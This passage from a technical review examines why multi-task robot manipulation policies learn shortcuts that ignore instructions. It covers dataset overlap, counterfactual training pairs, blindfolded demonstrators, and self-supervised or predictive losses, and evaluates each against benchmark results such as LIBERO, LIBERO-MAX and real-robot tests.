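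More pretraining tasks helped as well. The team pretrained policies on a quarter, half, and all of its own tasks, and on all of them plus the public data. After fine-tuning on 15% of the demonstrations, the robot completed more of each task with each increase in pretraining data. The benefit shrank when demonstrations of the new task were plentiful.

These results are good evidence that multi-task training makes later learning more efficient and the resulting policy more robust, but weak evidence about how the policy performs on novel tasks. The team did not expect the pretrained policy to succeed at its complex new tasks without fine-tuning and left it out of the main comparison. Fine-tuning on a single task can also bring back the conditions for a shortcut, because the same instruction then always accompanies the same kind of movement. The team did not test for this with counterfactual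 changes.

### Large datasets with little overlap

The number of tasks in a dataset can be misleading if the tasks come from separate laboratories. In Open X-Embodiment, each contributing group recorded its own tasks with its own robot, camera and background. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the contributing datasets, Bridge. In the simulated test, all three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in another dataset, RT-1.

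To find out how such a shortcut arises, Xing and colleagues measured the variety within 27 of the collection's datasets and the distance between them. They converted the first image of each attempt into a vector and defined diversity as

1 / E[exp(−t‖u − v‖²)]

where u and v are two vectors from the same dataset and t sets how close they must be to count as similar. If every image is nearly the same, the expectation is close to 1 and so is the diversity. The measure of distance between datasets is the same except that u and v come from different ones.

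The robot datasets were far less diverse than those commonly used to train vision models. Even DROID, which was designed to be varied, fell short by several orders of magnitude. The images also formed separate clusters with little overlap. The instructions differed between datasets too, but less than the images did. Xing and colleagues suspect that the larger visual differences lead policies to rely on the image instead of the instruction, because networks tend to learn the strongest regularities first.

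They also derived how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the camera's viewpoint, predicts a relevant one, such as the object's position. Take two datasets of equal size that have no viewpoints and no positions in common, and suppose viewpoint and position are independent within each. The viewpoint then reveals the dataset, which is one bit of information about the position. Dividing this by the average entropy of the two factors gives

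Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum, in bits, of the four entropies of viewpoint and position within the two datasets. With one viewpoint and one position in each dataset, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the viewpoint predicts the position perfectly. With four equally common viewpoints and four positions in each, C is 8 and Ī falls to one third.

Xing and colleagues interpret the lower value as a weaker shortcut, but the viewpoint still rules out half the positions, which is a full bit of information. Variety within each dataset makes this clue less useful relative to everything else the policy has to predict, but only overlap between the datasets reduces the information it provides.

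The researchers tested overlap on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and the policy succeeded in 20% of attempts when the viewpoints were swapped. They then added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both viewpoints. If all four combinations of object and viewpoint are equally common, the viewpoint now gives half a bit of information about the object, and Ī falls from 1 to 0.4. Success rose to 75%, and the observers no longer saw the policy perform the task paired with the viewpoint.

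Adding the third object also added training data, and the researchers did not run a control with extra demonstrations of the original two. But they also tested a second remedy that added no demonstrations, using an image model to generate the view from the other camera for every frame. This raised success to 55%, so at least part of the improvement probably came from breaking the link between viewpoint and object.

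They also edited images to swap objects between scenes. On a 0-to-1 measure of how far a policy followed the shortcut, this lowered π0's score from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation and from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real robot. The simulated policy still followed the shortcut most of the time.

More varied training data can make a policy worse if the variation helps identify the task. In simulated experiments with ten tasks, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, fell to zero when they swapped viewpoints between tasks at test time. The viewpoint carries one bit of information about the task when two viewpoints cover five tasks each, but log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, when each task has its own, which is enough to identify the task completely.

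Xing and colleagues conclude that adding more data with the same fragmented structure can harm generalisation, while the TRI LBM Team found that public data from Open X-Embodiment improved its policies. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things. The TRI policies received demonstrations of the test task, which could correct a wrong association, whereas the policies that reached for the can of Coke had to choose between tasks using what they had already learned.

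Developers have drawn similar conclusions about data collection. According to Xing and colleagues, π0.5's developers largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and instead used data that keep the tasks fixed and vary other factors systematically. Such data should help a robot do familiar tasks in new surroundings, but they do little to teach it to combine familiar steps into a novel task.

### One instruction, different actions

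Chen and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut without adding tasks. They had argued that the instruction was enough for π0.5 to choose the movement, and if so, recording more trajectories of the same kind should not help. Increasing the share of the original LIBERO demonstrations used for training from 25% to 100% did not help, as success on new tasks and after objects changed places stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the trained tasks.

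Their method, *Equivariant Counterfactual Training*, adds pairs of demonstrations with the same instruction but different actions:

(o, g, a) and (o′, g, a′), with a ≠ a′

In simulation, the researchers mirror or shift a recorded scene and transform the gripper's path in the same way. A controller then carries out the new path, and they keep the recording only if the attempt succeeds. The method can also sum the losses on both members of a pair before each update:

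L = ℓ(o, g, a) + ℓ(o′, g, a′)

A policy that uses only the instruction cannot reduce both losses to zero.

In the first attempt at this, the researchers mirrored each scene in the Object suite from front to back, and success on the trained tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring had changed the required action, but the most prominent landmarks still appeared in similar parts of the image. The instruction no longer determined which of two actions was right, and the difference was hard to detect in the camera image. This was in effect the problem of the cup with two valid grasps, except that only one action would work in each scene.

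Mirroring left to right, or adding a shift, separated the landmarks and restored success on the trained tasks. A useful pair therefore has to differ in both the action and the policy's observations. A developer who checks only that the recorded actions have become more varied can easily miss the second requirement.

The table shows success rates for π0.5 after objects swapped places in LIBERO-PRO. All three versions had the same number of training steps and batch size, and each figure is an average over three training runs.

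| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7% | 38.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% | 36% |
| Counterfactual demonstrations added | 72.1% | 71.1% | 51.8% | 29.5% | 56% |
| Added and trained in pairs | 74.4% | 70.8% | 55.5% | 34.7% | 59% |

The new data account for about 20 of the 23 points gained, and training in pairs accounts for the rest. On new tasks, average success rose only from 21% to 28%, with a 15-point gain in the Goal suite and no change in the Spatial suite.

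Results from the Spatial suite help to explain this. When the instruction named a new destination, the original π0.5 nearly always put the bowl in the old place, whereas the retrained policy did so in 3 of 30 attempts. But when the instruction named a different object, both policies still picked up the bowl. The counterfactual scenes had moved the destinations around, but every Spatial instruction in the training data concerned a bowl, so the retrained policy had learned to follow the named destination but not the named object.

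The researchers repeated the experiment on a real UR5e arm with a fixed total of 400 demonstrations. With all of them recorded in one layout, the arm succeeded in only 3 of 40 attempts with objects at new positions. Dividing them among four layouts raised this to 30, and training in pairs raised it to 35. Success in the familiar layout fell slightly, from 40 to 37 of 40. When objects swapped places, success rose from 4 to 20 of 20 attempts, although the researchers used separately trained models for that test because one of the four layouts overlapped with it.

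Where the demonstrations were recorded therefore mattered far more than how many there were. None of the layouts included the test positions, so the policy had learned to adjust its reach to the scene. But people had already demonstrated the tasks themselves, so the robot was only handling new instances of those tasks.

Some datasets already contain suitable pairs. In CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot must complete five tasks in a row, the same instruction occurs in different scenes with different actions. Pairing those demonstrations during training raised the share of completed sequences from 58% to 76% without any new data. Adding constructed scenes as well lowered the share to 71%, so more counterfactual data was not always better, though each result comes from a single training run.

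The benefit also varied between policies. GR00T N1.7 never succeeded in the Object suite after an exchange when trained in the usual way. With counterfactual data from all four suites, its success rate rose to only 7%.

Chen and colleagues vary the scene while keeping the instruction the same, so a policy can't determine the right actions from the instruction alone. But it could still ignore the instruction if each scene had only one demonstrated task. They mention an earlier method, CAST, that addresses this by adding different instructions and actions for the same scene.

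### Demonstrators who see less

The demonstrator's behaviour also matters. An expert with full information usually takes the shortest path, which differs from task to task. A demonstrator who lacks some of that information has to search, and the same way of searching may work for many tasks. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid information from the demonstrators but kept it in the recordings used to train the policy.

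In the robot experiment, people guided an arm to insert a peg into a hole of the same shape. For some demonstrations, software covered the hole in the operator's camera view, so the operator had to try different positions and angles until the peg went in. In another version, the operator saw a noisy image. The researchers trained a separate policy for each version on demonstrations with two shapes, a square and a star, and tested it on these and other shapes. Each noise level, including none, had 400 demonstrations across the two shapes. Each policy had a memory of earlier steps, which it needed to imitate a search.

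| Peg shape | Ordinary view | Moderate noise | Heavy noise | Hole covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (trained) | 71% | 100% | 46% | 96% |
| Star (trained) | 67% | 88% | 38% | 96% |
| Plus (new) | 20% | 96% | 21% | 100% |
| Ellipse (new) | 17% | 79% | 54% | 96% |

Covering the hole raised success on the new shapes from about one in five attempts to nearly all of them. Too much noise removed most of the benefit, and the operators then succeeded in only 58% of their attempts.

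The blindfolded demonstrations were longer, so part of the gain could have come from having more recorded steps. Zisselman and colleagues checked this in a maze game, where blindfolded players saw only their immediate surroundings. A policy trained on ordinary demonstrations scored well on its training mazes but poorly on new ones, even after they added enough ordinary demonstrations to match the total number of steps in the blindfolded set. They describe no such control for the robot.

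They also proved an upper limit on how much reward the policy loses, on average, when it meets tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. The part of the limit that depends on the variety of tasks is proportional to

√(I / m)

where m is the number of demonstrated tasks and I is the mutual information between the task and the demonstrator's internal basis for acting. Halving this part takes four times as many tasks, or a demonstrator whose actions draw on a quarter as much information about the task. Recording more demonstrations of each task reduces a different part of the limit and leaves this one unchanged.

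The proof assumes a finite set of actions, but the robot's actions are continuous. It also establishes only a guaranteed limit, so it does not predict how much a particular policy will improve. The experiments support the method better than the theory does.

Inserting a new shape is closer to a new instance of the same task than to a new task, because the robot can reuse the search it learned from the square and the star. Blindfolding the demonstrator helps only if the demonstrator can find the missing information by trial and error. If the demonstrator could not tell whether someone had asked for the cup or the bowl, trying different movements would not reveal the answer.

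## Self-supervised data as a remedy

In multi-task training, somebody has to demonstrate every task. *Self-supervised* training takes its targets, such as the next camera frame or the action between two frames, from the recording itself. It can therefore extract more from each demonstration and use recordings that don't demonstrate any particular task.

Averaging demonstrations into a mean trajectory removes the differences between them. To predict the next frame of a particular recording, or the action between two of its frames, a network needs information about how that recording differs from the average. Training on these self-supervised targets should therefore make the network keep information about the scene in its internal representation, where the policy can use it.

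### What prediction requires

How much the network has to represent depends on what it is trained to predict. *Inverse dynamics* means predicting the action that led from one observation to the next. In the four-step reach, each action is a target position, and the next frame shows the arm there, so a network that represented only the arm could infer every action perfectly. Inverse dynamics therefore rules out learning an average path, but it doesn't require the network to find the object.

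Predicting the next frame is harder, because the frame includes the object. But a 20 by 20 pixel object fills only 0.8% of a 224 by 224 image, so a network can predict nearly the whole image without representing the object. Similarly, a model trained by cloning can remove most of its loss by predicting the mean trajectory.

Even if the representation contains the object's position, the policy may not use it. Training often minimises a sum of two losses:

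L = L_BC(E, π) + λ · L_self(E, q)

E is the encoder that turns observations into the representation, π is the part of the network that outputs actions, q is the part that predicts the self-supervised target, and λ is the weight of the second loss. The second loss does not depend on π, so if a shortcut already predicts the demonstrated actions, adding this loss does not train π to use the object's position. In the thought experiment about the chess book, a network that also had to predict the board after each move would need to represent the pieces, but it could still choose its moves by following the red arrows.

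Self-supervised losses should help more against averaging than against replay, because averaging still leaves some cloning error to reduce. In the reaching example, the mean trajectory leaves 4% of the loss, and a network that already represents the object has less to learn before it can remove it.

### An inverse loss for one-shot imitation

Dasari and Gupta tested an inverse dynamics loss in simulation. Their policy watches a video of one robot arm doing a task and then does the same task with a different arm. A transformer computes a representation hₜ from the video and the frames so far, and two of the training losses are

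L_BC = −ln p(aₜ | hₜ)

L_INV = −ln p(aₜ | h̃ₜ, h̃ₜ₊₁)

Here p is a mixture distribution over actions. The tildes mark representations of images that the researchers randomly shifted, cropped and recoloured. Both losses have the same target, but for the inverse loss the network also receives the next frame as input. The two losses share most of the network, including most of the layers that output actions, so the inverse loss also trains part of the policy. A third loss trains the network to predict where the gripper will appear in the image some steps later.

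The training data covered 16 tasks, each pairing one of four objects with one of four bins, with 100 starting positions per task. The table gives the results from new starting positions. The baseline is a recurrent network, which reads frames in order and carries a memory forward.

| Method | Reached the object | Picked it up | Put it in the right bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.4% | 92.5% | 88.8% |
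| Recurrent baseline, cloning loss only | 38.8% | 26.3% | 23.8% |

Picking one of the four objects at random would be right 25% of the time, so the baseline often failed to infer from the video which object to take. But the two methods differ in architecture and losses. The additional losses raised the recurrent network's success from about 20% to 40%, while the transformer did roughly twice as well as the recurrent baseline even without the inverse loss.

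Dasari and Gupta also removed one component of the full method at a time and trained on 480, 800 or 1,600 demonstrations. Without the inverse loss, the policy did worse than the other versions on two of the three datasets, and more than 25% worse with 1,600 demonstrations. Yet the cloning loss in training was nearly identical with and without the inverse loss, and the benefit didn't show up in the held-out loss either.

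They conclude that the inverse loss preserves information that a policy needs to act robustly but not to minimise the cloning loss. The result supports the first half of the argument for self-supervision, although it doesn't show what that information is. The better policy may have located objects more reliably or recovered better from small errors, and either improvement could leave the cloning loss unchanged.

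The method did less well with unfamiliar objects. After training on 1,200 tasks with 26 objects, the full method picked up the right one of four new objects in 50% of attempts, compared with 23% for the recurrent baseline. It put the object in the right bin in only 23% of attempts, about the same as the best baseline's 22%. The policy could often find and grasp a new object but then took it to the wrong place, although the video showed where it should go. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inverse loss, because the baselines also had different architectures.

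### New targets and new situations

Self-supervised methods draw on three kinds of data, which differ in what they add to the demonstrations.

| Source | New situations | New robot actions |
|---|---|---|
| Additional losses on the same demonstrations | No | No |
| Play and failed attempts, relabelled with what they achieved | Yes | Yes |
| Video without action labels | Yes | No |

Additional losses only give the network new targets. They can change what it represents, but they leave every link between scene, instruction and action in the demonstrations unchanged, so a replay policy that fitted the demonstrations will still fit them.

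New targets can nevertheless be useful when nobody recorded which task each demonstration shows. A network that clones such data has to average over the possible tasks. An inverse dynamics model instead predicts the action from the current and next frames, which removes much of the ambiguity because the next frame shows what the demonstrator did. If a gripper can turn either way before grasping a cup's handle, the next frame shows which way it turned. Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna (2023), in *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation*, argue that inverse dynamics suits this kind of pretraining. They also found that earlier theories did not adequately explain its advantage and derived a new explanation.

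Cui, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMo*, combine inverse dynamics with prediction of the next frame and do not need recorded actions. One network infers a short code zₜ for whatever happened between two frames, and another uses the code to predict the representation of the second frame:

zₜ = q(hₜ, hₜ₊₁)

ĥₜ₊₁ = p(hₜ, zₜ)

The main loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between ĥₜ₊₁ and hₜ₊₁. The code has far fewer dimensions than the representation, so it cannot simply carry a copy of the next frame. After pretraining, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a policy on the same demonstrations.

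The table compares it with a frozen encoder whose weights were random.

| Encoder | Kitchen (chores, of 4) | Block pushing (blocks, of 2) | Push-T (share of target covered) | LIBERO Goal (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 3.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 80% |
| DynaMo | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 93% |

A random encoder was nearly good enough for the kitchen and LIBERO Goal, so those scores are weak evidence of what the network learned to represent. Block pushing and Push-T are better tests. In the block task, Cui and colleagues looked up the frames that each encoder encoded most similarly. DynaMo matched the positions of both the large robot arm and the blocks, while other self-supervised methods matched only the arm's.

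They also trained versions without some of the components. The next table gives each version's performance as a percentage of the full method's.

| Version | Kitchen | Block pushing | Push-T | LIBERO Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inferred code | 72% | 35% | 97% | 41% |
| Inverse dynamics only, with recorded actions | 100% | 54% | 70% | 11% |

On LIBERO Goal, inverse dynamics alone succeeded about 10% of the time, no better than always performing the same task and far below the random encoder's 80%. This fits the reaching example, in which a network can infer the action from the arm and ignore the objects. It need not conflict with Dasari and Gupta's result. They trained their network with both the inverse and cloning losses, so the cloning loss could still make it represent the objects.

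In the real-robot test with a multi-fingered hand, DynaMo succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, while the next-best self-supervised method succeeded in 8. The policy was a nearest-neighbour lookup table, so DynaMo's representation improved replay by producing better matches.

In *ACT-JEPA*, Vujinović and Kovačević (2025) train a policy to predict its future observations along with its actions. The policy predicts encodings of the observations instead of pixels, so it can leave out unpredictable detail. They report success rates in simulation up to 10 points higher than the best imitation baseline's.

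In the implementation, however, the future observations are the robot's own joint states. The policy receives a camera image but never has to predict what will happen to an object. A policy that outputs the mean trajectory could also predict the average joint states, and doing so would again remove most of the loss in the four-step reach. The architecture can also accept images as targets, and predicting them would require more information about the scene.

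### Play and failed attempts

An attempt that fails at one task may succeed at another. Suppose someone asks a robot to put a cup on a plate, and it drops the cup in an open drawer. The recording becomes a correct demonstration if we relabel it "put the cup in the drawer". Singh, Jang and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Scalable Multi-Task Imitation Learning with Autonomous Improvement* to learn from a robot's own attempts.

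In *play data*, there isn't an intended task to begin with. People control the robot and do whatever they like with the objects, as in *Learning Latent Plans from Play* by Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2020). A later frame from the recording then serves as the goal. The loss for a goal k steps ahead is

−ln p(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊ₖ)

When k is 1, this is the inverse dynamics loss, except that the later frame is the policy's task input. At run time, the user replaces that frame with an image of the desired result. The loss therefore trains the policy to act on its goal, whereas an auxiliary inverse loss mainly trains the representation.

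Play also weakens the link between scene and task. If play in one kitchen leads to eight outcomes equally often, the scene leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about the task, which the policy has to resolve using the goal. Relabelling provides examples of different actions for different goals in the same scene, which the policy needs to stop replaying behaviour based on the scene alone.

Relabelling has its own shortcut, because the goal image usually shows the arm as well as the objects. A policy can reduce its loss by moving the arm to its position in the image, whether or not it moves the objects. The labels can also be misleading. If a cup rolled into the sink by accident, relabelling treats the robot's movement as a way of putting it there. And if the robot never opens a drawer, even by accident, the data will contain no example of it.

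### Predicting the future from video

Video of people and robots is much easier to collect than demonstrations with recorded actions. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) describes a VLA trained in three stages. The network first learns to predict future frames from human and robot video without action labels. It then learns to predict both future frames and actions from robot recordings. Finally, it is adapted to particular tasks and a particular robot.

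Like ACT-JEPA, it predicts an encoded version of each frame instead of the pixels, but its targets come from camera images. A video network called V-JEPA 2, which stays frozen, encodes them. For K future frames, the loss is

L_pred = (1/K) Σᵢ ‖ĥₜ₊ᵢ − hₜ₊ᵢ‖²

where hₜ₊ᵢ is the encoded frame i steps ahead and ĥₜ₊ᵢ is the prediction. The policy also receives the predictions as input when it chooses an action, so it can use them directly.

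The first two rows of the table compare policies with the same robot data and training budget. None of the policies was trained on data from the robustness benchmark LIBERO-Plus.

| Training | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data, no prediction | 96.05% | 65.49% |
| Robot data, with prediction | 96.28% | 69.05% |
| Prediction and video pretraining | 97.40% | 72.70% |

On ordinary LIBERO, where scores are close to the maximum, prediction made almost no difference. On LIBERO-Plus, it added 3.6 points, and the video stage added about the same amount. Removing only the prediction loss from the full system lowered its LIBERO-Plus score by 5.1 points. These figures are averages over three evaluation seeds, so they do not show how much the results vary between training runs.

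When the researchers hid all predicted frames at run time, success on LIBERO fell from 97.4% to 93.1%. The policy therefore used its predictions but could complete most familiar tasks without them. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input, because training never hid the predictions without also hiding the past frames.

The full system scored higher than OpenVLA-OFT when the arm started in a different position (73.5% against 31.9%) and when the layout changed (89.9% against 74.2%). It did worse with a moved camera (41.5% against 56.4%) and with image noise (55.2% against 75.8%). The two policies have different pretrained backbones, so prediction may not explain these differences. None of these tests changes the goal, so a replay policy could improve on them too.

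### Changes in the middle of a task

PLaW-VLA is a *world-action model*, a policy that predicts future observations as well as actions. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared five such models with eight ordinary VLAs and one hybrid, VLA-JEPA.

The benchmark has 8,000 pairs of simulated attempts. Both attempts in a pair begin with the same actions, but in one, something changes when the gripper first comes near the object: the target or its destination moves, the camera shifts, the image becomes noisy, the lighting or background changes, or new objects appear. The other continues without the change. Because the earlier actions are identical, the difference in success measures the effect of the change.

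Every policy did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The table averages the published results within each group, giving every policy equal weight.

| Measure | 8 VLAs | 5 world-action models |
|---|---|---|
| Success without a change | 66.6% | 62.5% |
| Loss over all changes | 17.5 points | 18.9 points |
| Target or destination moved | 34.0 points | 33.9 points |
| Camera shift or sensor noise | 26.6 points | 29.1 points |
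| Appearance changed or clutter added | 4.6 points | 7.1 points |
| Obstacle added | 4.8 points | 4.1 points |

World-action models, which learn to predict the scene, had no average advantage over VLAs when the target or destination moved. We would expect one if learning to predict the scene made policies respond better to it, because the robot then has to change its path. Results varied widely within each group. MolmoAct2 and π0.5, both VLAs, had the highest success rates after a change, at 66.9% and 65.7%, while the two best world-action models reached 59.3% and 57.7%. The success rate of Fast-WAM, another world-action model, fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when its images became noisy.

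Zhang and colleagues warn that the policies also differ in size, training data and how they run, so the benchmark cannot isolate the effect of prediction. Small losses can also be misleading. SmolVLA lost the fewest points, but it succeeded in only 26.1% of attempts without a change, and it failed in more than half of those same cases when a change was introduced. In tests on 800 of the pairs, the researchers varied how often policies received a new observation. Success remained lower after a change at every setting, which suggests that slowness to notice the change does not alone explain the failures.

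### A different object in a familiar scene

Moving an object does not change which object the robot should pick up. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether world-action models, as well as VLAs, choose the object named in the instruction. It used LIBERO's Object suite and, like Fang and colleagues' experiments, changed only the instruction. The newly requested object was visible and within reach, and the policies had seen it in training. The table shows which object each policy went for and how often it completed the original task or the new one.

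| Policy | Went for the requested object | Completed the requested task | Went for the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (VLA) | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (VLA) | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM (world-action) | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA (world-action) | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |

Of the two world-action models, LingBot-VA predicts future frames together with its actions, while FastWAM learns to predict video during training but generates its actions directly at run time. Both nearly always repeated the task that belonged to the scene, so predictive training is not enough to prevent replay. The study did not train the same policy with and without prediction, so it cannot show whether prediction reduced replay slightly or made it worse.

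Together with the PLaW-VLA results, this suggests that predictive training mainly makes policies more robust when the task stays the same. The benefit extends to new starting positions and layouts, which PLaW-VLA handled well, but not reliably to changes in appearance, since noise and camera shifts still caused many failures. There is no comparable evidence that predictive training makes a policy choose a different object on request.

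The instruction did affect the policies. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a random sentence, LingBot-VA's success rate on the original tasks in the Object suite fell from 99.6% to 49.2%. FastWAM's fell only from 100% to 87.0% in that suite, but it fell from 97.0% to 4.8% in the Goal suite, where the scene does not identify the task. An instruction can therefore affect how well a policy performs without determining which object it picks up.

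A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the internal states of the two VLAs, identified the newly requested object almost perfectly, even though the robot usually reached for the old one. This is direct evidence that a network can contain information that its policy does not act on. It is weaker evidence that the network had found the requested object in the image, because the probe used the states belonging to the instruction's words, which already name the object.

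Before π0.5 was fine-tuned on demonstrations, its internal states for different instructions grouped mainly by the object named, but afterwards those in the middle layers grouped mainly by the scene. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that this shift caused the failures, but we would expect it if the demonstrations made the task easier to infer from the scene than from the instruction. It also suggests that fine-tuning on such data may stop useful knowledge from pretraining from controlling the robot.

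### Shortcuts in the prediction itself

A network that predicts video can learn the same shortcut as a policy. Suppose every recording of one table shows the arm picking up the soup. The most accurate forecast for that table is then the arm reaching for the soup, and the network can produce it without using the instruction. A policy that acts on this forecast will also reach for the soup.

Driving models that predict how the surroundings will look if the car follows a given path have a related problem. Each training scene usually includes only the path the driver took. Bae (2026), in *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?*, argues that a model can therefore confuse the effect of the car's movement with what usually happens in that kind of scene. Bae's method calculates how a chosen path would shift the car's viewpoint and uses the result to guide the prediction. This improved forecasts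 for paths the driver had not taken, most clearly for paths unlike any in the training data.

Another solution is to change the targets. In *UWM-JEPA* (2026), a simulator starts from a recorded moment and carries out a randomly chosen series of actions, and the network learns to predict the result instead of the recorded future. Different actions then lead to different targets from the same starting point, so a network that ignores the actions cannot reach a low loss. After this training, the part of the prediction that depended on the actions was about as large as the part that did not.

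The method needs access to the simulator's internal state, so it cannot produce such targets from ordinary video. A real robot could collect similar data by returning objects to the same positions and trying different actions, but this would take the extra robot time that using video was meant to save.
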